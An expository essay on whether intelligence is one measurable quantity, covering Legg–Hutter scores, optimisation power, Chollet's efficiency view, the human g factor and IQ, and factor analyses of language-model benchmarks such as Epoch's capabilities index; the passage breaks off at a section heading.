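The replies to the no-free-lunch theorem again require a choice of how much weight to give each environment, and that choice can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 in one environment and 0.2 in another, while agent B scores 0.4 and 0.6. With equal weights, A leads by 0.55 to 0.50, but with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, B leads by 0.54 to 0.41.

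Legg and Hutter hoped that Kolmogorov complexity would set the weights without relying on anyone's preferences. But the length of a program depends on the language or, in their terms, on the reference machine that runs it. Switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one. Those bits hardly matter when measuring the complexity of a long string, but they can change the weights a lot, because each bit changes a weight by a factor of two.

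If both environments above have equally long descriptions on one machine, A leads. But on another machine, where the second environment's description is one bit shorter than the first's, the second environment counts twice as much, and B leads by 0.53 to 0.43.

Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that rankings could change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect could be. They constructed an environment in which an agent that takes the same first action as AIXI gets no reward from then on, while an agent that takes any other first action gets the maximum reward forever. They then chose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. With that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores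 at least 0.999. By similar means, they can bring any computable agent, even one that does nothing, as close to the top score as they like.

Such machines are contrived to make a particular agent do badly, and Leike and Hutter call two of theirs unnatural. Measures based on ordinary programming languages might well give similar scores to most useful systems. However, nobody has found an accepted test of what makes a reference machine natural. One researcher proposed ranking machines by how easily others could simulate them, but the calculation has no stable answer. Another idea is to allow only machines that can simulate some standard machine with a short program, but someone then has to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because it depends on the choice of reference machine.

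Comparing agents by dominance requires no weights, but Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently in a way that could affect their reward, some environment gives full reward to the first and none to the second. So a machine can surpass people at "every task" only if that means every task on some limited list. Genewein and colleagues suggest that one could restrict the score to tasks of current and future human interest. That is sensible, but a strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, and the list would depend on what people want.

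### Optimisation power

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure in 2008 that starts from what an agent achieves. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's own preferences and counts those at least as good as the one it got:

optimisation power = log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good)

If only 1 outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the one an agent achieved, the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review from 2023, gives the example of getting the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or one in four, are at least that good, so this is worth 2 bits.

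The measure is attractive because it applies equally to a chess program, an engineer and natural selection. But it uses only the order of the outcomes. Suppose three investments would earn $100, $99 and $1. Choosing the second scores about 0.58 bits, and it would score the same if it earned $2. The review tries to fix this by accounting for how good each outcome is, but then an imagined catastrophe that could never happen can make the score arbitrarily low. The review leaves the search for a better measure open.

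Someone also has to decide how likely each outcome would have been without the agent. A commenter on the review points out that it is easy to get a taco in Berkeley and hard to get one in a desert, so getting the same taco can score very different numbers of bits. An agent can also score well through luck and persistence, without any thought. If it draws 1,024 outcomes at random and keeps the best, it has a 63% chance of scoring at least 10 bits.

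Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as the number of bits an agent scores in any one domain. "Efficient" means that the resources an agent uses matter as well as the result. "Cross-domain" means that one must combine results from chess, cookery and medicine, and so must again decide how to weight each domain. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact figures for the vast majority of real problems. One reader asked how intelligence in this sense differs from wealth, which also helps people to get unlikely things they want, and Yudkowsky postponed his answer to the next day's post.

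### Is one reward enough?

*Reward Is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, makes a bolder claim, about how intelligence comes about rather than how to measure it. It proposes that an agent that learns to maximise a single reward in a rich enough environment could acquire all the abilities people associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that seeks only to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and perhaps mislead other squirrels about where they are.

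Even if this is right, it does not make intelligence one quantity, because a single goal may produce many abilities, and they need not grow at the same rate. Two companies, for example, can both maximise profit and be good at entirely different things.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that many real tasks have several objectives, which one number may not capture. Suppose a delivery robot has three plans, each scored out of 10 for speed and for safety. The first scores 10 and 0, the second 0 and 10, and the third 4 and 4. Most people would choose the third. But its weighted average is always 4, and whatever the weights, one of the other plans averages at least 5, so a robot that maximises a weighted average will never choose it.

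Defenders of a single reward can answer that the designer should combine the marks differently. Multiplying them gives 0, 0 and 16, so the balanced plan wins. This is correct, but the designer has to know in advance which trade-offs people will accept. Vamplew and colleagues argue that an agent which keeps its objectives separate can adjust more easily when priorities change.

### Efficiency instead of skill

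François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, thinks that measuring performance is not enough to measure intelligence. If two people speak equally good French, but one has lived in Paris for ten years and the other has studied for six months, most people would say that the second is better at learning languages. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it has had. His puzzles show a few examples of an unfamiliar rule for changing a coloured grid, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid.

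Legg and Hutter take nearly the opposite view. Their score favours agents that learn quickly from data, because early mistakes reduce reward, but it does not account for how much computation or built-in knowledge an agent uses. They argue that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They would also give a high score to an impossibly large table that lists a good action for every situation. Chollet would give such a table hardly any credit, since all its skill was there from the start.

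The disagreement affects which systems count as superintelligent. A model trained on thousands of times as much text as anyone could read might surpass every human expert and still learn less efficiently than a child. It would be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, which concerns performance, but not by one based on efficiency. Performance seems more useful for predicting what a system can do to the world, while efficiency is more informative about how it will cope with something new.

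Chollet's definition still requires a choice of weights, because it averages over a set of tasks and his formula includes a value for each. It also requires a common unit for prior knowledge and experience. Nobody has a good way to measure how much of a person's head start comes from hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

### Realists and pluralists

Some researchers think better mathematics could solve these difficulties, while others think the whole search is a mistake. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call the first group realists and the second pluralists, and attribute five assumptions to each.

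| Issue | Realists | Pluralists |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Intelligence follows universal mathematical principles | Different species and systems use different algorithms |
| The best design | One optimal algorithm exists | Many designs work well, each in its own niche |
| Why minds differ | They are different approximations to the same ideal | Each arises from a particular agent's dealings with its environment |
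| Parts and wholes | General features explain any advanced intelligence | Researchers can extract an algorithm for one task at a time, but not for the whole |
| Comparison | All minds fit on one scale, or a few | Different minds have no common scale |

Oldenburg and colleagues use Legg, Hutter and Chollet as examples of realism, and take their examples for pluralism mainly from animals. Desert ants find their way home by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked, which works well on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest. An octopus does much of its neural processing in its arms. A realist would say that ants and people solve the same problem, finding a good route, in different ways. Pluralists reply that "route planning" is a human description and that the ant has no such problem.

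The ant seems a poor example for the pluralists. An animal that combines distances and directions to get home is solving a navigation problem, whether or not it has the concept, and one can compare its error with a hiker's. But ranking ants, octopuses and hikers by intelligence also requires weighting one ability against another, and here the pluralists have a stronger case.

Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism has a drawback. If intelligence is whatever lets a creature succeed in its own setting, every surviving species has it, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Realism does not guarantee a single ranking of systems, because the best possible algorithm could depend on how much time, memory and energy are available. People can also combine the views, for example by believing in one underlying process but testing each ability separately because no usable universal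 test exists.

The division also affects which dangers people take seriously. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists tend to see superintelligence as the main risk and look for general ways to control it, while pluralists tend to worry about particular systems in particular settings, such as biased software in criminal courts.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, suggests judging definitions by their usefulness. He borrows his criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought that a scientific definition should be exact, fruitful, simple and reasonably close to ordinary usage. Chen compares six accounts of intelligence by these standards and favours one based on predicting the future and benefiting from the predictions. But in his own best-known case, Carnap concluded that people had been using "probability" for two separate concepts, the degree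 to which evidence supports a claim and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covered both.

"Intelligence" may likewise cover several concepts, including performance and efficiency. A single number could still be a good summary if abilities rose and fell together, because most reasonable weights would then give much the same ranking. Whether they do is an empirical question, which psychologists have studied in people for more than a century.

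## Do human intelligence tests measure one quantity?

People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary will probably also be better than average at repeating digits backwards and at imagining how a shape looks from behind. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, think no result in psychology has been replicated more often. It is the main evidence that human intelligence is one quantity, but only some of its possible explanations involve such a quantity.

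### Spearman's g

The British psychologist Charles Spearman first described how scores on different mental tests tend to rise together in *General Intelligence* (1904). At a boys' preparatory school, he compared marks in Classics, French, English and mathematics with musical ability and the ability to tell two notes apart. A correlation of 0 means that two scores have no linear relation, and 1 means that they rise together perfectly. All 15 correlations were positive, from 0.40 between musical ability and telling notes apart to 0.83 between Classics and French. Musical ability was more closely related to mathematics (0.51) than to telling notes apart.

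Spearman concluded that all these activities draw on "one great common Intellective Function", which psychologists now call the g factor. After correcting for measurement error, he estimated that it accounted for 99% of the differences between pupils in Classics, 49% in music and 19% in judging weights. These estimates came from only 24 children in one school and 22 music pupils in the other. His correction also sometimes gave impossible correlations of 1.01 or 1.04.

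Factor analysis, which grew out of this work, is a method for finding a few underlying variables that could account for a table of correlations. Suppose three tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, and each score has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of this variance as possible. The three tests are interchangeable here, so they get equal weights. Multiplying the table of correlations by the weights (1, 1, 1) gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 in every row, which is twice the original weights. This multiple, 2, is the component's eigenvalue and also the variance it captures, which is 67% of the total of 3.

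The 67% figure overstates how much the tests have in common. Even if the tests were uncorrelated, the first component would capture 33% of the variance, because it could be identical to one of them. A stricter model counts only the variance that the tests share. If g correlates at 0.71 with each test, any two tests will correlate at 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5, and g will explain 0.71², or 50%, of the variance in each. This model therefore gives 50% instead of 67% for the same data.

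The gap is similar in real data. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* used four tests taken by about 27,000 people in a large British health study. The first component explained 55% of the variance, but g in the stricter sense explained 40%. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* used a different set of four tests from the same health study, taken by 76,783 people, and reports that g explained 38.9%. So g does not explain around half of the differences in test scores, and often more.

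Kovacs and Conway point out that any table of all-positive correlations must yield a general factor that correlates positively with every test. Finding a general factor therefore adds no evidence beyond the correlations themselves, and the fact that they are positive still needs explaining.

Correlations between scores on different mental tests are positive almost everywhere they have been studied. Warne and Burningham, in *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations* (2019), reanalysed 97 samples containing 52,340 people. Of these, 71 samples produced a single factor directly, and 23 of the other 26 produced several factors that themselves reduced to one. The first factor explained 45.9% of the variance on average, similar to the figure for Western samples. According to *The Psychologist*, a British magazine, a general factor in every dataset need not be the same factor each time, though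 that is the obvious explanation.

The correlations also make the choice of weights much less important than it was for the imaginary systems A, B and C. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the total scores on two sets of ten tests, with no tests in common, will correlate at 0.91. In practice, *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that people's ranking on g differs little from one diverse battery to another. A single number is therefore a reasonable summary for comparing people.

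*Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* describes g as one of the best predictors of performance at school and work, though it argues that other factors add to the prediction. *Intelligence and Educational Achievement* (Deary et al., 2007) studied more than 70,000 English children and found a correlation of 0.81 between g at age 11 and a general factor in exam results at 16. The link with job performance is weaker. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett et al., 2022) lowered the standard estimate of the correlation from 0.51 to 0.31, so test scores would explain about a tenth of the differences in performance between workers.

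### Is g a cause or a summary?

Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, ask whether g is like temperature or like an economic index. If several thermometers hang in each of many rooms, their readings will correlate because the temperature of each room affects all the thermometers in it. An economic index summarises measures that tend to move together, but it doesn't cause any of them. Researchers have proposed at least three ways in which g could be like the index.

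The earliest came from the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson. In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) invented ten "tests", each scored by adding up a particular set of dice. Some dice counted towards several tests, but none counted towards more than five, so there was no general factor. Two of the tests used 20 and 21 dice and had 5 in common, which gives a correlation of 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24. Thomson and his students threw 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary boys, and the scores still passed Spearman's mathematical check for a general factor.

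Thomson warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction. He had shown only that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish it from many small, overlapping factors. He later developed this into a theory in which each test draws on a sample of the mind's many "bonds", a word he deliberately left vague. *Measuring mental capacity* fits a modern version of the theory to test scores and finds it statistically indistinguishable from the g model, although the two imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

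Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, defends Spearman by arguing that a bond which can help with any test is already a piece of general ability, so Thomson had only divided g into parts. This is a good objection to Thomson's later theory, but it doesn't work against the dice he used in 1916, because none of them counted towards more than half of the tests. Thomson did have to arrange the overlaps carefully, though.

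Another explanation, called mutualism, is that abilities help each other to grow. A child with more words can reason about more things, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed this in 2006 and compared the mind to a lake. Clean water, plants and fish may all do well in the same lakes because each benefits the others, without any general "lake factor". In their model, each ability grows until it reaches a steady level:

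xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼ xⱼ, for every other ability j

Here xᵢ is the final level of ability i, Kᵢ is the level it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is how much each point of ability j adds to it. Suppose the K's vary equally and are unrelated, so that a person's K for vocabulary doesn't help predict their K for reasoning. With two abilities and both M's at 0.27, the final levels correlate at about 0.5. With ten abilities, M's of 0.075 produce the same correlation. When all the M's are equal, the model predicts exactly the same pattern of correlations as a g model in which every test depends equally on g.

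Mutualism also predicts how abilities grow, which researchers can check by testing the same people more than once. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* tested 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. People with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and people who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted the changes better than a g model did. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) replicated the result in 227 children aged 6 to 8. This is good evidence that vocabulary and reasoning support each other, but it covers only those two abilities and does not rule out a common cause as well.

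Kovacs and Conway's own explanation, process overlap theory, descends from Thomson's. They propose that most tests require some of the same executive processes, such as staying focused on a goal and ignoring distractions. These processes act as a bottleneck, so someone who loses track of the question will fail a verbal puzzle and a spatial one alike, however good their verbal and spatial skills are. Once attention is adequate, the result depends mainly on the specific skill. The theory therefore predicts that test scores will correlate less among able people, and Kovacs and Conway (2019) cite large analyses that find this.

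If that is right, a single score is least informative at the top of the human range, where extrapolations to superintelligence start. But the pattern may not hold at every age, since *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* found little sign of it in children.

Some genetic evidence also supports the view that g is a real cause. *Learning Abilities and Disabilities* reports that genetic correlations between diverse cognitive abilities are above 0.50 and often near 1.0, which means that largely the same genetic differences affect verbal, spatial and memory skills. Genes that influenced a single underlying property of the brain would produce this overlap, but mutualism could also produce it, because a gene that improved memory would indirectly improve the other abilities that memory helps to develop.

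Brain damage seems to count against the idea of a single ability, since an injury can ruin someone's spatial skills and leave their verbal skills intact. Defenders of g can answer that such injuries affect only the specific abilities. Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders, suggested that g reflects a general property, such as the speed of mental operations, rather than an ability. Nobody has found a property that accounts for most of the differences in g. The condition of the brain's white matter, which Kovacs and Conway consider a promising candidate, explains about 10% of them.

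Correlations between test scores can't settle on their own whether the tests measure one quantity, and the other evidence is mixed. The question matters for cognitive optimisation because a single quantity, such as temperature, can be raised directly, whereas an index can be legitimately raised only by improving the abilities it summarises.

### What an IQ score means

An IQ score gives a person's rank in a population. The test's publisher tries it on a large sample, converts each raw score to a rank, and assigns IQs so that they follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone with an IQ of 115 did better than about 84% of people, and someone with an IQ of 130 did better than about 98%.

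Like Celsius, the IQ scale has no meaningful zero, so someone with an IQ of 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 100.

Very high IQs are also hard to measure because so few people have them. On a perfect bell curve, about 1 person in 741 has an IQ above 145, so a sample of 2,000 would contain two or three such people, far too few to rank anyone above that level with confidence. About 1 person in 76 billion would have an IQ of 200, and 76 billion is roughly nine times the number of people alive. Reports of children with IQs around 200 usually come from an older formula, which divided a child's "mental age" by their actual age and multiplied the result by 100. A five-year-old who did as well as a typical ten-year-old scored 200.

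In 2017 Son predicted that computers would have an IQ of 10,000 within 30 years. Modern IQ scores express a person's rank in a population, and a score of 10,000 would mean a rank of 1 in a number with more than 94,000 digits. The prediction has no meaning on this scale, because there is no population in which a machine could hold that rank.

Lower IQ figures for AI also need careful interpretation. If a chatbot answers as many questions correctly as a person with an IQ of 130, it has matched that person's score on that test. The person's score also helps predict their other abilities, but only because psychologists have found that these abilities are correlated in people. They may not be correlated in the same way in AI models.

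### Can people raise their intelligence?

Average test scores rose substantially during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn. The gains were uneven. Kovacs and Conway report gains of up to 15 points per generation on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete abstract patterns. The gain on vocabulary and mental arithmetic was only 2 or 3 points in half a century. If everyone had acquired more of one quantity, we would expect the scores to have risen more evenly.

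The trend can also reverse. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn Effect and Its Reversal Are Both Environmentally Caused*, found that Norwegian conscripts' scores rose with birth year until the mid-1970s and then fell. The same rise and fall appeared between brothers, so a change in the population's genes is an unlikely explanation.

IQ scores hide these changes because publishers periodically restandardise their tests and reset the average to 100. If a new teaching method improved everyone's thinking by the same amount, the average IQ would be 100 again after the next revision.

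Schooling raises intelligence test scores. When Norway extended compulsory education from seven years to nine, municipalities made the change at different times, so researchers could compare otherwise similar boys. *Schooling in Adolescence Raises IQ Scores* (Brinch and Galloway, 2012) estimated that each extra year added 3.7 IQ points at about age 19. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated the effect at 1 to 5 points a year, depending on the method.

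Higher scores need not mean higher g. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) uses data from about 1,000 Scots who took an intelligence test at 11 and a range of tests at about 70. The results best fitted a model in which education had improved specific skills directly, without raising g. This is still a benefit, since people use specific skills.

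Brain training has done worse. In *Putting Brain Training to the Test* (Owen and colleagues, 2010), 11,430 people practised computer tasks several times a week for six weeks. They improved at every task they practised but showed no general improvement on other tests, even closely related ones. *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) reviewed 145 comparisons from 87 publications and found no convincing benefit for reasoning or other skills unlike those practised.

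These results are compatible with mutualism, because it predicts that improving one ability will raise the others only slightly. In the ten-ability version above, a lasting gain of ten points in one ability would eventually raise each of the others by about two. With a hundred abilities and the same correlation of 0.5, it would raise each of them by less than one. A study of a six-week course could easily miss effects this small, especially if they take years to develop. They would also be of little use to someone playing memory games to improve their general intelligence.

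Nobody has found a method that reliably raises all of an adult's abilities together. People can deliberately raise their test scores, and years of schooling improve useful skills, but both fall short of increasing a single quantity.

### Ranking people and groups

People were ranking races by intelligence before intelligence tests existed. Francis Galton, who later coined the word "eugenics", did so in *Hereditary Genius* (1869). In 1905, Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first practical test in Paris, designed to find schoolchildren who needed extra help. Binet objected to treating a child's intelligence as fixed.

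Others ignored the objection. The US Army tested about 1.7 million recruits during the First World War, and in 1923 the psychologist Carl Brigham used the results to rank immigrants from different parts of Europe, though he withdrew his conclusions in 1930. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, whom the state had labelled feeble-minded.

Tests could also help people schools had overlooked. Thomson devised his first tests to find able children in rural Northumberland. *An intelligent Scotland* records that his one-room research group in Edinburgh later distributed more than a million tests in one year.

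Estimates of average IQ for whole countries first appeared in 2002 and have been controversial since, as Warne (2022) notes in *National Mean IQ Estimates*. Even accurate averages would not explain why two groups differ. If scores on one test can rise by 15 points in a generation, a gap of that size between two populations could come from differences in schooling, health or familiarity with tests.

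The best-known attack on intelligence testing is *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. He argued that psychologists had treated a statistical abstraction as a real thing inside the head and then used it to rank people. He also pointed out that factor analysis can describe the same scores with several separate abilities and no g. He accused Samuel Morton, a nineteenth-century skull collector, of unconsciously biasing his figures to fit his views on race.

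Gould's critics answered the last two points. The psychologist John Carroll replied that the separate abilities themselves correlate, so analysing those correlations produces a general factor again. *The Mismeasure of Science* (Lewis et al., 2011) remeasured about half of Morton's skulls and found his measurements largely accurate, though philosophers have since disputed parts of its case. Gould's first point holds up better, since it is close to what Thomson showed with dice. But g can still be used for prediction, because an index can predict things without being a thing in the head.

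In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), the philosopher Stephen Cave argues that claims of superior intelligence long served to justify colonial rule and the exclusion of women, and that the same assumption, that the cleverest are entitled to rule, affects how people imagine intelligent machines. Someone who believes this may well expect a superintelligence to take over. This could explain part of the fear's appeal, but it does not show that the fear is unfounded. A machine would need particular abilities to gain power, but it would not need a right to rule.

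## Do the abilities of AI systems fall on one scale?

AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, just as people do. Since 2023, researchers have treated language models, the systems behind chatbots, as test-takers and applied Spearman's methods to their scores. The common factor among models appears at least as strong as the one among people. But it may have more mundane causes, and models that can win medals in programming contests still miscount coffee mugs.

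### Factor analyses of language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors explained 82% of the variance. The factors corresponded roughly to comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Correlations between the factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51, and Burnell and colleagues concluded that the abilities of language models are "not monolithic". Twenty-nine models is a small sample for 27 tasks, and the three factors fitted the scores rather poorly, but a second method better suited to small samples gave similar results.

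A larger study came closer to finding a single scale. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. They had expected to find four narrower factors as well, but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading.

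The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the three factors in the smaller study all correlate positively. One could therefore extract a general factor from them, as Carroll did with the separate abilities that Gould preferred.

The 66% figure probably overstates how much AI abilities in general have in common. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams. Three of those nine measured knowledge, and they correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99. None of the 12 tested spatial ability. The tests were also long, with a median of 300 questions, so chance affected the scores less than it affects people's scores. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge these points but note that even the verbal tests in a standard human battery correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

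*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) studied about 100 publicly available models and found that a small number of underlying abilities could account for their scores. Families of models differed only in how efficiently they turned training computation into those abilities. The approach also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests. This success is a good reason to summarise many scores with a few numbers, though more than one may be needed.

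### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The research organisation Epoch AI does reduce each model to one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index can compare models that never took the same tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
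- α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

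Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, so that a model 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty scores 73%. One can then link models that share no test:

1. Model X scores 50% on the easier benchmark and model Y scores 73%, so Y is 10 points above X.
2. On the harder benchmark, Y scores 50% and model Z scores 73%, so Z is 10 points above Y.
3. Z is therefore 20 points above X, and the harder benchmark is 10 points more difficult than the easier one.

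Nobody knows the slopes in advance and the scores are noisy, so Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. On 4 November 2026 it published a Bayesian version of the method, which, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. The calculation starts by treating a wide range of capabilities and difficulties as equally likely, then uses the scores to work out which values are plausible, with a separate noise level for each benchmark. Epoch reports the average of the plausible values for each model and a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% gives little information about ability.

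Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, scored 136.6 in September 2024, with a 90% range of 133.0 to 138.0. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025. Epoch estimates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since o1-mini, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. A gain of 14 points is about enough to raise a model's score on ARC-AGI from 20% to 80%. By November 2026 the two highest-ranked models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

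The index is not a ratio scale, so these scores do not make GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI treats it as an interval scale, on which a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere. But the equal steps come from the formula, which is why *General capability*, an essay on the units used to plot AI progress, compares the index to IQ. Equal steps on the index also need not match equal steps in other measures. When Epoch launched the index, for example, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete, as measured by the evaluator METR.

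Because every slope is positive, the formula also contains the strong assumption that a model with a higher index should score higher on every benchmark, apart from noise.

### A second component

The assumption that abilities fall on one scale holds fairly well among language models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that Epoch's index, which then combined 39 benchmarks, predicted individual scores closely. In a separate principal component analysis, the first component captured about half the variance and had positive weights of similar size on the benchmarks that mattered most. Epoch filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the models look a little more alike than they are.

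The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. Tests of agents, such as operating a computer, had positive weights on it, while video understanding and very hard mathematics had negative weights. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. Two models with the same index can therefore differ predictably, with one better at operating software and the other at mathematics.

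Epoch now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model might score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may have a low index even if it excels in its own field.

### Why scores might rise together

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability affects performance on every task, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want every ability. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' spending on specialised training data is probably better evidence,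 though such training could also improve other skills.

A model's size and release date could also produce a common factor. Among schoolchildren of all ages, those with bigger feet have larger vocabularies, because older children have more of both. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing children of the same age. Suppose that, among models released in the same year, scores on a law test and a coding test are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the average on both tests rises from 40 to 50 to 60 over three years, with equally many models each year, the correlation across all the models is 0.73, which is also the average correlation in Ilić and Gignac's data.

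In those data, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that a curve based on size explained 25% of the variation in that factor. This leaves most of the variation unexplained, but models also differ in their training data, computation and release date. Someone who believes in a single scale could accept all this and reply that the scale is real enough for practical purposes if more computation improves every ability, but that reply works only if the abilities do improve together.

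Correlations between scores also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmark Profiling* that a benchmark score hides the mix of skills a task requires. A law exam and a biology exam may correlate partly because both require careful reading. *General capability* points out that the choice of benchmarks depends in turn on the models. A test that all models pass, or all fail, cannot distinguish between them, so researchers have little reason to keep using it.

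Even a strong common factor among models would not show how the abilities within one model are related. Among cars on sale, faster ones tend to have more comfortable seats because expensive cars have both, but tuning a car's engine does not make its seats more comfortable. The smaller factor analysis hints at this in AI, since models with extra training in following instructions tended to do better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and worse on language modelling (−0.50).

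### Jagged abilities

In 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called language models' odd mixture of strengths and weaknesses "jagged intelligence". The best-known attempt to measure this jaggedness against human abilities is *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, it borrows from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in a hierarchy with g at the top and broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below.

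Hendrycks and colleagues adapted human tests for ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. A student who could do university mathematics but remembered nothing from one lesson to the next would be very unusual, and we couldn't use the correlations between human abilities to predict what else that student could do.

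Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system could score 90% on processing speed and 0% on memory storage and still get 9 points from the two, but he doubts that something unable to retain new information can count as generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) deals with the same problem by using a range of averages, some of which penalise weak domains much more than others do. For example, a system with 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth has an ordinary average of 90%, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0.

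*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) interprets the definition as requiring parity in every ability in the profile, so the systems tested in 2025 fail regardless of their total scores. It also finds that the definition fails to specify whether it is enough for a system to perform well when someone prompts it.

The later framework *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) compares a system with a sample of people on ten cognitive faculties and reports where it falls on each, without combining the results into one score. One of its hypothetical systems beats the median person on all ten faculties, and another beats everyone in the sample on all ten.

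### Humanity's First Exam

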